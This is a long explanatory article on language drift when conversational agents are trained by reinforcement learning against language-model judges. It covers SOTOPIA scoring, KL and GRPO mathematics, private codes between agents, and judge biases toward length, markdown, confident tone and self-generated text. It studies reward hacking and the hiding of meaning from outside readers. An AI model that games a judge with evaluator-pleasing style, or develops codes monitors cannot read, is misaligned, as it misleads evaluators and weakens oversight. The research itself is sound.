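# Drift Toward Evaluator-Pleasing Style When Language-Model Judges Reward Agent Dialogues

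## What does it mean for a language model to judge conversations between agents?

A language-model agent is a large language model that holds a conversation to get something done, such as selling a chair or settling a quarrel. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces text, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the kind of text that received higher rewards. For open-ended conversation, the reward usually comes from a second language model, which reads what the agents said and scores it.

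In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) showed human raters an example conversation as a guide to scoring. Two agents play Donovan and Noah, friends choosing a film. Donovan's private goal is to get Noah to watch a comedy. Noah has other tastes, and neither agent can see the other's goal. Donovan suggests a comedy, adapts his argument when Noah hesitates, and offers to buy him a boba tea. They settle on the comedy. A reader outside the conversation reads the transcript and gives Donovan 9 out of 10 for reaching his goal. In training, a language model rates conversations on the same scales, and the agent learns from scores like this 9.

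An *agent* is a language model that takes turns in a conversation in pursuit of a goal. Its *policy* is its current rule for choosing what to say, which training changes. An *episode* is one complete conversation. The *judge* is the language model that reads a reply or an episode and returns a score, and the *rubric* is the set of written criteria in the judge's instructions. A *reward model* learns to predict scores, often a judge's, so that training can use predictions that take little compute.

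The *KL penalty* needs a little more. It is a training cost that grows as the policy's word choices move away from those of its starting model (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, the measure of distance between two probability distributions). With the penalty in place, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where x is the conversation so far, y the agent's next utterance, R the reward, π the policy, π₀ a frozen copy of the starting model, and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model would use some stock phrase 2% of the time and the trained policy uses it 20% of the time. The logarithm is then ln 10, about 2.3, whenever the phrase appears. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, set β at 0.02 for agents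 that play team games. At that strength the phrase costs roughly 0.05 units of reward per use. If the scorer pays more than that for it, the phrase spreads anyway.

### The SOTOPIA environment

The film conversation is a task from SOTOPIA, a simulated social world used in much of the research on training social agents. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues built it to evaluate agents, and *SOTOPIA* (2023) mentions using its scores as rewards only as a future possibility.

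A task combines a scenario, two characters and a goal for each. OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted the 90 scenarios and 40 characters, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Pairing each scenario with five pairs of characters gave 450 tasks. Each character has an age, an occupation, a personality, moral values, a decision-making style and a secret. For example, a character named Donovan secretly released classified government information online. Each agent receives the setting and its own goal, but not the other agent's goal. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for 100 dollars, and the buyer is instructed to get it for 80 dollars while the seller is instructed to get 90.

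How much the agents know about each other depends on their relationship. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything in each other's profiles except the secret. Acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and some public facts, and strangers see nothing. The agents then take turns, and on each turn an agent can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when an agent leaves or after 20 turns.

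The judge then scores each agent separately on seven dimensions. The last column gives the scores for Donovan in the raters' example.

| Dimension | Scale | What the judge assesses | Donovan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal | 9 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character | 9 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned anything new and important | 2 |
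| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether ties and reputation improved or suffered | 3 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost | −1 (the tea) |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it let its secret out | 0 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws | 0 |

The overall score is the plain average of the seven dimensions, which for Donovan is 22/7, or about 3.1. This is better than it looks, because two of the scales have a maximum of zero and two have a maximum of 5, so even a flawless episode averages only 5.7. An agent that already keeps its secrets and breaks no rules can therefore raise its average only through the other five dimensions.

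For each dimension, the judge has to write out its reasoning and give a whole-number score. Under believability, it must check whether the agent repeats the other's words for no reason and whether it is "overly polite considering the context". So Zhou and colleagues foresaw that an agent might be too polite. But this is only one of several checks for one of the seven scores, and a warm phrase that slightly lowers the believability score may well raise the relationship score enough to make up for it. The rubric has no item on length.

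### Why a model does the judging

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run code against tests, but no such check exists for whether Donovan handled Noah well. Yu and colleagues add that in social tasks the quality of a single utterance is only loosely tied to the final result. A misleading claim in a negotiation can secure the better deal, whereas in mathematics a correct answer usually requires correct steps. Some remarks don't directly advance the goal but keep the other party talking.

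People can score conversations between agents, and Zhou and colleagues hired raters to test whether GPT-4 could do the job instead. Of 235 candidates, 43 passed the qualifying round. Two raters scored each episode, each taking 10 to 15 minutes at $12.40 an hour. Rating an episode therefore cost about $4 to $6, which is affordable for their sample of 222 episodes.

Reinforcement learning needs far more episodes. The game-playing agents of He and colleagues play 288 episodes per policy update, and the main results come from a version trained for 180 updates, or nearly 52,000 episodes. Raters working at SOTOPIA's pace would need at least 17,000 hours to rate that many conversations. They could not do the work in advance, because each update requires new conversations from the current policy.

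He and colleagues get round this by picking conversations that do have an answer key. In hidden-role games such as Werewolves, players argue over who secretly belongs to the other team, and the rules declare a winner at the end. Most conversations that anyone would want an agent for don't end that way. Most methods for training social agents therefore still learn from a language-model judge, as He and colleagues report, even though they consider such judges expensive, noisy and open to exploitation. (Expensive, that is, next to a rule that costs nothing to apply. Next to 17,000 hours of human reading, a judge is cheap.)

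Using a language model as a judge is justified only if its scores rise and fall with the scores people would give. Researchers can test this on a sample of conversations before training starts. But training then produces conversations unlike the sample, and the judge's scores have to track people's scores on those too.

### Three ways to turn a judgment into a reward

The judge's parameters stay fixed in all the designs that follow. The designs differ in how much text the judge scores at once, and in whether the policy learns from the judge directly or from a model that imitates it.

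In *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 reads each finished conversation and scores every participant on the seven SOTOPIA dimensions. The combined score is that participant's reward, which the training algorithm passes back from the last turn to the earlier ones. A single model plays all the roles, so both speakers learn while GPT-5 stays fixed. Because the reward covers the whole conversation, a poor turn can earn credit when the conversation ends well. GPT-5 therefore also checks individual turns, and a turn that fails, for instance by mixing languages, gets a turn-level reward of zero.

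*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used whole-episode scores more simply. GPT-4 rated how far each agent had reached its goal, the researchers kept the highly rated conversations, and the agent learned to imitate them. Some of those conversations came from the agent talking to a copy of itself and others from GPT-4 talking to GPT-4, so GPT-4 could be rating its own conversations as examples for the agent. The training update doesn't use the score as a number, but the score still determines which conversations, and therefore which style, the agent copies. Training changes the agent but not GPT-4.

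**The judge scores each utterance.** After each of the agent's utterances, the judge in *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drafts two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, including goal advancement, "relational attunement" and contextual coherence. The paper calls this judge a reward model, but it works from written criteria. The utterance's score for each quality is the share of criteria it passes. The reward for the turn is a weighted average of the six scores, multiplied by 0.3, and the final turn also earns a score for the outcome. The judge also proposes the weights, favouring rapport early in the conversation and the goal in the middle.

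This gives the agent much denser feedback than one number per episode. It also gives the judge unusual latitude, because it writes the criteria after seeing the utterance. A persuasive utterance might therefore influence the criteria used to score it. Training updates the policy and an auxiliary network that predicts future reward. The agent's conversation partner is a separate model that does not learn.

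*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) studies a simple case of utterance scoring. A model predicts what a person says next in an everyday dialogue between two people, and a judge scores how similar the prediction is to the real reply. The human side of the dialogue is fixed text, so only the model being trained can change.

**A reward model imitates the judge.** Yu and colleagues consult their judge before the agent's reinforcement learning begins and then put it aside. They start from conversations that GPT-4o held with itself. GPT-4o, with the whole transcript in view, marks how much each utterance contributed to the result, and the method multiplies that mark by the score for the episode:

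$$r_t = G \cdot A(a_t,\tau)$$

G is the episode's score, A is the contribution of utterance a_t to the conversation τ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and r_t is the utterance's label. If an episode scores 9, an utterance with a contribution of 0.5 gets a label of 4.5. Yu and colleagues compute this label for goal completion, relationship and knowledge, put the three on a common scale and average them. A reward model, built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, then learns to predict the label from only the conversation up to that point.

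The reward model thus learns first, while GPT-4o and its labels stay fixed, and the policy then learns from the fixed reward model. The policy inherits any errors in GPT-4o's judgments that the reward model has learned, plus any the reward model makes in copying those judgments. Because the reward for an utterance is given before the partner replies, the reward model also has to predict how the partner will react.

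Whether the partner learns is a separate choice from how the agent receives its score. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulated user first, then holds it fixed while the agent practises with it. In the self-play of Jiang and colleagues, every improvement in one speaker also changes the other. The choice matters for language because two speakers who learn together can settle into private conventions. A fixed partner cannot adapt to the agent, so a change in the agent's wording has to come from the reward or the partner's quirks.

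### Language drift

*Language drift* is a change, during training for reward, away from the way people use the language. The term is older than today's agents. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) applied it to agents that researchers fine-tuned on an external reward without constraining their language, and *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) to communication protocols that diverge from human language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, turn the idea into a formula:

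$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

P^HL is the distribution of human language, which describes how likely people are to produce each possible continuation of the prompt x. The drift of a policy π is its average KL distance from that distribution. Nobody can compute this in practice, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge. Because the formula compares the whole range of things a speaker might say, a policy can drift a long way while each of its sentences remains good English. For example, an agent that begins every reply by thanking the other person for sharing their perspective makes no grammatical error, but it has all but stopped using the many other ways people begin a reply, and each of those adds to its drift. The KL penalty might not catch this, because it measures distance from the starting model,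 which may already have been effusive.

Sullivan and Koller look for new but internally coherent language in the reasoning that models write before they answer. They deliberately exclude drift that resembles *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. This includes *judge-driven drift*, in which language shifts toward whatever wording the scoring model overrates. Its counterpart is *co-adaptive drift*, which arises when speaker and listener learn together and develop conventions that others don't share.

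In co-adaptive drift, there is no reward unless the listener understands the message. Judge-driven drift has a weaker check of this kind. Noah's reaction to Donovan's speech about comedies matters only to the extent that it affects the score from the judge, or from the reward model standing in for it. How does an agent's wording change when the reward comes from a reader outside the conversation?

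## How does language drift when agents adapt to each other?

Before language models judged conversations, researchers studied language drift in pairs of agents with no outside reader. A speaker sends a message, a listener acts on it, and both learn from whether the action was right. The need to be understood protects the language from drift much less than one might expect.

A toy game makes the reason plain. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021), Jacob, Lewis and Andreas analyse a speaker that sees one of two situations and sends either "push red" or "push blue" to a listener, which then picks an action. The expected reward is

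$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\sum_{o,m,a}p(o)\,S(m\mid o)\,L(a\mid m)\,R(o,a)$$

where o is the situation, m the message, a the action, S the speaker's policy and L the listener's. The message appears in both policies but not in the reward R(o,a). Suppose the speaker starts sending "push blue" when red is right, and the listener starts pushing red on receiving "push blue". The sum comes out the same. English is one of two equally good codes, and nothing in the reward favours it. If the listener cannot change, on the other hand, a speaker that swaps the words loses reward. Jacob and colleagues describe a case in which two agents that both learn abandon the English meanings altogether.

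### Two translators and the English between them

Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela produced this drift in real sentences in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. One agent translates French into English, and a second translates that English into German. Each first learned its own task from translated TED talks. The researchers then trained the pair together on image captions, scoring only the German. The second agent learned to make the correct German caption more probable given whatever English it received, and the first agent's reward was the log of that probability.

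Both agents were learning, and the listener was also the scorer. Neither saw a correct English caption at this stage, but the researchers had one for every image, so they could measure the drift directly with BLEU. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its word sequences overlap with those of a human translation.

| Training on the captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
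| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the German translator learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both translators learn | 12.38 | 24.51 |

Training both agents improved the German score by about 8 points and cut the English score by more than half. But three quarters of the improvement could be had by letting the German translator adapt to captions, with the English left unchanged. Letting the English degrade added only the remaining 2 points or so, and even that gain is uncertain, since the German score had a standard deviation of 1.5 across three runs. Good German also did not require degraded English. When Lee and colleagues added rewards for fluency and for fit with the image, the English score recovered to about 26 and the German score reached about 28.

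One French caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, but the English came out as "a old teaching black watching on the table", with "table" repeated five more times. The English omits the man, yet the German translator still wrote "mann", and its only mistake was turning the jacket into a shirt. The repetition arose partly because training did not reward the English translator for ending a sentence. It kept going, so the researchers had to cap each message at the length of the French original.

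The drift affected some words more than others. Where the human English had "to", the drifted agent produced it 22% of the time, compared with 55% for an agent with an extra reward for fluency. For nouns, the rates were nearly equal, at 38% and 39%. The German translator evidently did not need much of the grammar. As the agent drifted, the number of distinct words it used across the caption set rose from 2,867 to 3,197, while the number per sentence fell from 12.0 to 9.2.

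Some words changed their meaning. In 15 of the 35 captions where the human English has "child", one trained model wrote "punk" instead, although nothing in the training data connects the two words. This is the same type of swap as in the toy game, but with a real vocabulary. "Punk" worked as well as "child" once the German translator had learned to translate it as "kind".

### A speaker, a listener and two pictures

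In the translation game, the drift is visible in the text. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Angeliki Lazaridou, Anna Potapenko and Olivier Tieleman of DeepMind asked how well people could use language that had drifted. A speaker and a listener look at the same two cartoon scenes. The speaker describes the target scene, and the listener has to pick it out. Guessing would be right half the time. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The researchers built an easy set of 1,000 pairs and a difficult set in which the two pictures are more alike.

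The researchers used a *joint listener*, which learns alongside the speaker, and a *fixed listener*, which learns beforehand from human captions and then never changes. Those captions were chosen to share as few words as possible with the other picture's captions. People also played as listeners, giving 400 answers for each speaker. Each session mixed messages from several speakers so that people wouldn't learn one speaker's habits.

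A speaker trained only on reward succeeded on 98% of the difficult pairs with the listener it was trained with, but on only 50% with people, which is chance. The speaker started with 100 meaningless symbols and no English, so this isn't strictly drift. But it does show that training a speaker only to be understood by its partner can produce a language that people don't understand.

A better example of drift is a speaker that had already learned to caption pictures in English. Before it was finetuned on the reward, it scored 0.77 with a joint listener and 0.78 with people. Finetuning without a KL penalty raised its score with the joint listener to 0.82 but lowered its score with people to 0.62. With a KL penalty, the scores were 0.79 and 0.69, so the penalty reduced the loss with people but did not prevent it.

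### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues divide language drift into three types, each with its own measure.

*Structural drift* is a loss of fluency or grammar. It is measured by log p(m), the log-probability of the message m under a language model that was trained on ordinary English and takes no part in the game. The captioning speaker averaged −8.6 before the game. After finetuning without a KL penalty, the average fell to −442, with messages that began "it is camping" and then repeated "camping". With the penalty, it fell only to −11.8.

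*Semantic drift* occurs when a message's literal meaning no longer fits its target, as when the speaker writes "tree" for the ground or "punk" for a child. The researchers measured it with log p(m | i), the log probability that a separate captioning model assigns to the message m given the target image i. This score also drops when the grammar collapses, because gibberish is improbable for any image. The researchers therefore also measured the share of the message's content words that appear in human captions of the target. That share fell from 0.73 to 0.33 in the speaker finetuned without a penalty.

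*Pragmatic drift* is a divergence between the interpretation the speaker relies on and the one a person would give the message. No property of the text reveals it directly, so the researchers compare listeners:

$$\Delta = \text{success with the joint listener} - \text{success with people}$$

They then tested whether pragmatic drift could happen on its own. Instead of writing messages, the speaker chose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. The speaker learned from the reward which caption to choose, while its partner learned how to respond.

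In one test, the speaker chose *Mike has a hat*, although Mike had a hat in both pictures. A human listener could only guess, but the joint listener picked the right picture. The two agents had come to use the sentence for something it doesn't say. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest it might have meant that Mike's hat was yellow, or even that the target picture had darker pixels, but they did not establish which.

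Such conventions grew as the researchers trained more of the two networks. They first kept both image-processing parts frozen, then trained the speaker's, and finally trained both.

| Parts that learn from the game, besides the listener's language network | Joint listener | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's choice of caption | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Also the speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
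| Also the listener's image network | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

Of this 12-point movement, 8 points come from the partner doing better and 4 from people doing worse. If these human scores are also based on 400 answers each, the 4-point fall is about two standard errors, so the evidence that human listeners are harmed is weaker here than the evidence that the agents share a private channel.

The sign of the gap can also be misleading. When a simple rule picked human captions at random, with no learning by the speaker, the gap was −0.07, because people understand captions better than a small network does. A gap of zero can therefore already include some private convention. The gap's rise as the agents gain more freedom to adapt matters more than its sign.

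This type of drift is the hardest to catch by reading transcripts. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of the field, lists BLEU and log-likelihood among the usual measures of drift. Both would give *Mike has a hat* an excellent score, because a person wrote it about that picture.

### What changes when the listener is fixed

A fixed listener is the closest early counterpart to a judge. It scores messages and supplies the reward, but does not change as the speaker trains. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers with a fixed listener. One used reward finetuning with a KL penalty, and another continued training on captioning while it played the game. The other two were *rerankers*, which leave the captioning model unchanged, sample 20 captions from it and learn only which one to send. The product-of-experts reranker scores how well a caption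 suits the pair of pictures, while the noisy-channel reranker estimates how likely a listener is to identify the target from the caption.

| Speaker | Joint listener | People, after joint training | Fixed listener | People, after fixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned with KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Captioning practice alongside the game | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
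| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Three of the four speakers did better with people after training against the fixed listener. The fourth, which kept training on captioning, did slightly worse. The fixed listener had learned from human captions and could not adapt if the speaker developed a new code, as one would expect from the toy game.

All four speakers still scored higher with the fixed listener than with people, by 1 to 12 points. The average gap was 6.5 points. It was only 1.5 points when Lazaridou and colleagues used the same listener to test the same four types of speaker after joint training, where it had not supplied the reward. Four speakers are too few to be sure, but a larger gap is what one would expect if the speakers had learned some of the listener's quirks. The fixed-listener results don't include the speaker finetuned without a KL penalty, which drifted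 furthest in the joint game, so they don't show how far an unrestrained speaker would drift.

A fixed listener can also change a speaker's style without any private meanings. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, trained a speaker to summarise a passage for a frozen question-answering model. That model read only the summary, and the speaker's reward was the overlap between that model's answer and the correct one. With no length penalty, the summaries grew from about half as long as the passage to more than 70%. With a heavy penalty, the speaker dropped function words and wrote in a telegraphic style. The researchers measured these changes in style directly. The reward caused the extra length, but this was a legitimate way to earn it, since a longer summary is more likely to contain the answer.

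### From small networks to large language models

These are mostly historical results from small models. Lee and colleagues' translators each had a single recurrent layer of 256 units, and the networks in the picture game were not much larger. Even Stöpler and colleagues' speaker had only about 60 million parameters. A present-day agent starts out knowing far more English, so it has more that it could lose. Also, none of these games involves a conversation of several turns.

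Still, a similar arrangement exists at modern scale. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two large language models together. One describes an activation (a list of numbers from inside a third model) in English, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. The reward is the accuracy of the reconstruction. The researchers point out that this reward does not depend on the description being readable, or even related to the activation. They found that starting from models already trained to summarise text and adding a KL penalty was enough to keep the descriptions readable.

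Even when descriptions stay readable, they can become less literally true while becoming more useful to the partner that reads them. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a replication with a 7-billion-parameter model in which joint training raised the share of variance that the reconstruction captured from 0.61 to 0.70. Over the same training, the share of plausible claims in the descriptions fell from 21% to 7.6%, according to a language model that checked them against the source text.

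False claims in a description might be padding that the partner ignores, or they might carry a code. One way to find out is to give the descriptions to a reader that never trained with the writer. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did this with synthetic data whose true content was known exactly. In all five runs of standard training, the pair developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. An independent reader could make little use of that wording, although it still relied on the true claims. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested two publicly released pairs. An outside reader did as well as the trained partner with one pair's descriptions, but less well with the other's.

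Drift can also appear in models that write for themselves. Sullivan and Koller trained several copies of small language models on school mathematics, rewarding only the right final answer. For two of the three model families, copies trained this way were worse at following each other's reasoning than copies trained on worked examples. Each copy used its own reasoning during training and had no second agent to adapt to, so a wording could work for one copy and be of little use to another.

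However, garbled text alone does not show that agents have formed a code. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports language drift in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that learned to play social dilemmas. The drift came from a numerical fault in which the probabilities the models assigned while generating text no longer matched those used in the training update. This led to poor updates, and the models often stopped following the required answer format.

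## How does a judge's score change the way agents talk?

A frozen judge cannot take part in a private code, but it can still change how an agent talks, simply by scoring some wordings higher than others. To see how, split its score into two parts:

$$S(x,y)=Q(x,y)+B(x,y)$$

x is the conversation so far and y is the agent's next reply. S is the judge's score, Q is the quality the developers want to measure, and B is a bonus for surface features such as length or a warm tone. B is negative when the judge marks a feature down. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call Q − S the "proxy gap", which here equals −B.

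If a judge adds the same bonus to every reply's score, however large, the differences between scores stay the same, and so does the training. Drift occurs only when the bonus varies among the replies an agent might give. A judge can therefore cause a lot of drift even if its average score matches people's exactly.

### From score to probability

When the reward is the judge's score, the training objective with a KL penalty has an exact solution:

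$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{S(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

As before, π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the solution, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't increase the expected score minus the penalty. This means S − β ln(π/π₀) has the same value for every reply, and solving for π gives the formula.

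Suppose Noah hesitates about the comedy, and Donovan's agent has only two ways to answer. The plain reply is "It's only ninety minutes, and you can pick next time." The polite reply first thanks Noah for being so open about his preferences, then makes the same offer. Both replies have a quality of 7, but the judge scores the plain one 7 and the polite one 8, so thanking Noah adds a bonus of 1. The starting model gives the plain reply 80% of the time and the polite one 20%.

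With β = 1, the polite reply's new share is

$$\frac{0.2\,e^{8}}{0.8\,e^{7}+0.2\,e^{8}}\approx 0.40$$

With β = 0.25, the same calculation gives 93%. The average score rises from 7.2 before training to 7.4 and then 7.9, although no reply is better than before. Anyone who measured progress with the same judge would report an improvement.

Because S is a sum, the exponential splits into a factor for quality and a factor for the bonus. A point of bonus therefore raises a reply's odds exactly as much as a point of quality, by an amount that depends on β. With β at 0.02, the value He and colleagues used, a bonus of only 0.05 multiplies a phrase's odds by about 12.

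The polite style also has an advantage because the starting model already produces it. A third reply might be better, with quality 9 and no bonus, but the starting model might produce it only once in a thousand attempts. At β = 1, its probability rises to 0.5%. At β = 0.25, it reaches 20%, against 74% for the polite reply, even though the third reply scores one point higher. It becomes more likely than the polite reply only when β falls below about 0.19.

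### How GRPO magnifies a small bonus

The formula describes where training would end up if it could weigh every possible reply. Real training works from samples. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several replies to the same prompt and learns from how their scores compare. Each reply gets an *advantage*:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

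where r_i is the score of reply i and G is the number of replies in the group. The update makes the words of a reply more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies this way with groups of eight.

In the film example, a group of eight replies would contain both plain and polite ones 83% of the time, so most updates would compare the two styles. The better argument, which appears in one reply in a thousand, would be in less than 1% of groups, so updates would rarely involve it.

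The division by the standard deviation adds a second effect. Take two groups of four replies:

| Scores in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Top reply's advantage | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7.1 | 7.025 | 0.0433 | 1.73 | 0.075 |

The top reply gets the same advantage whether it leads by 1 point or by 0.1. (Some software computes the standard deviation with n − 1, which gives an advantage of 1.5 in both rows.) If the four replies in the second group are equally good, the extra 0.1 is entirely bonus, and it is the only signal for that update.

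Liu and colleagues have a judge score replies in whole numbers, but to separate replies more finely, they use the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, as the reward. If the judge gives a 90% probability to 7 and 10% to 8, the reward is 7.1. This average reflects real differences in quality that whole numbers would hide, as well as the judge's slight preferences in wording.

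Random errors of the same size would also produce an advantage of 1.73, but they would favour different wordings in different groups and largely cancel out over thousands of groups, while a consistent bonus for thanks would not. The bonus matters less when the replies in a group differ widely in quality, because a tenth of a point then barely changes any reply's advantage. Style should therefore count for more as an agent improves and its replies become equally competent.

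Some variants of GRPO leave out the division. The top reply's advantage is then ten times smaller in the second group than in the first, so a slight bias gives only a slight push. The push still goes in the same direction each time, so drift would still happen, but more slowly.

Two other details of GRPO affect how agents word their replies. Every word in a reply receives the same advantage, so any phrase that often appears in high-scoring replies can spread, whether or not it raised the score. The version that Liu and colleagues use also averages over the length of each reply, so a low score reduces the probability of each word less in a long reply than in a short one. This can make an agent wordier even if the judge doesn't reward length.

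### What judges overrate

The cleanest way to measure the bonus real judges give is to change a text's length or formatting without changing its content. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) did this with five judges. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long with nothing of substance added. Other pairs compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, the markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The table shows the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other.

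| Judge | Preference for the longer version | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges favoured padding. Claude Sonnet 4's value of −0.12 suggested a slight preference against it, but with 50 pairs that could easily be chance. The preference for markdown was stronger and more widespread, and it exceeded people's preference for it. Two annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average in a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

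Newer judges seem to penalize padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026 on answers to mathematics and science questions. Each question had a clearer answer and a muddier one, both correct, and a language model padded one of the two with redundant phrases. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older judges, chose the muddier answer 13 percentage points more often when it was padded. The 2026 judges did not favor padding but overcorrected, choosing the clearer answer 10 to 19 points less often when it was padded. An agent trained with one of these newer judges might learn to be terse.

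Two other studies look at length in ordinary answers, where content also varies. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). In contrast, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found that when four judges compared summaries of 200 news articles, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. When the researchers held every summary to a tenth of the article's length, the slightly longer one still won 57%. Neither study isolates the effect of length. A longer summary may well cover more of the article, and a near-zero correlation could hide a preference for length that something else in the answers offsets.

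#### Tone

A confident tone can raise a judge's score. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models assessed job interviews that had the same technical content but differed in how much the candidate hedged. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model credited 7 of 11 confident candidates with at least a basic grasp of the subject, but only 2 of 11 hedging ones. With so few candidates, much of the gap could be due to chance. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gives stronger evidence. When the researchers made one of two competing answers more assertive, the probability of a verdict in its favour rose by 0.04 to 0.11 with an ordinary judging prompt. A different prompt cut the effect to 0.02 or less, so the effect depends partly on the judge's instructions.

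Lukassen and colleagues also tested judges on answers that a model had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the clearer answer was rewritten this way, the 2026 judges chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often, the largest effect in any of these studies. This is weak evidence about friendliness, though, because the result pools all four tones. One of the angry versions includes the phrase "for crying out loud" in a sum about the price of two cars, and judges may be right to mark that down. As Lukassen and colleagues point out, the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, and clarity was the better answer's only advantage.

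None of these experiments varies politeness or agreeableness alone, and the nearest evidence is correlational. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges to compare about 50,000 pairs of replies overall and on 87 attributes, then estimated how much each attribute counted toward each judge's overall choice. For Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, empathy counted for more than correctness.

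#### Text like the judge's own

An agent is often built on a model from the same family as its judge, or has been trained on text the judge generated, as in SOTOPIA-π. If judges overrate writing like their own, such an agent begins training already close to the style they reward.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges for self-preference using yes-or-no criteria, the format that SocialRL uses to reward its agents. For computer code, each criterion was a test that a program could run, so the researchers knew the right verdict. They counted how often each judge marked failed tests as passed. Eight of the 12 judges made this mistake significantly more often with their own code than with code from unrelated models. GPT-5 made it 20 times as often, though that ratio compares two small error rates, since GPT-5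 was right on 97% of all its verdicts.

In medical chat, the setting closest to an agent's conversations, six judges overrated their own replies and four underrated them. The correct ratings are also less certain here because the researchers had to use the majority vote of five judges as the reference. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for criteria about accuracy, which is a concern for any agent whose reward depends on how it comes across.

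Part of this preference probably comes from style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared pool. The sets differed by model but carried no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know which model had picked each set, but it returned when a set was labelled as the judge's own, even if the label was false. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which compares judges' scores for their own text with a separate estimate of its quality, also lists the text's style among the factors that influence self-preference.

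Familiarity might explain why. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that a judge tended to prefer the answer whose wording it found more predictable, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and a measure of surprise. The answer pairs mixed English with other languages, and predictability explained only part of the preference. However, Zarei and colleagues used one of their summarising models as a judge and found no overall preference for its own summaries.

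#### From these tests to training

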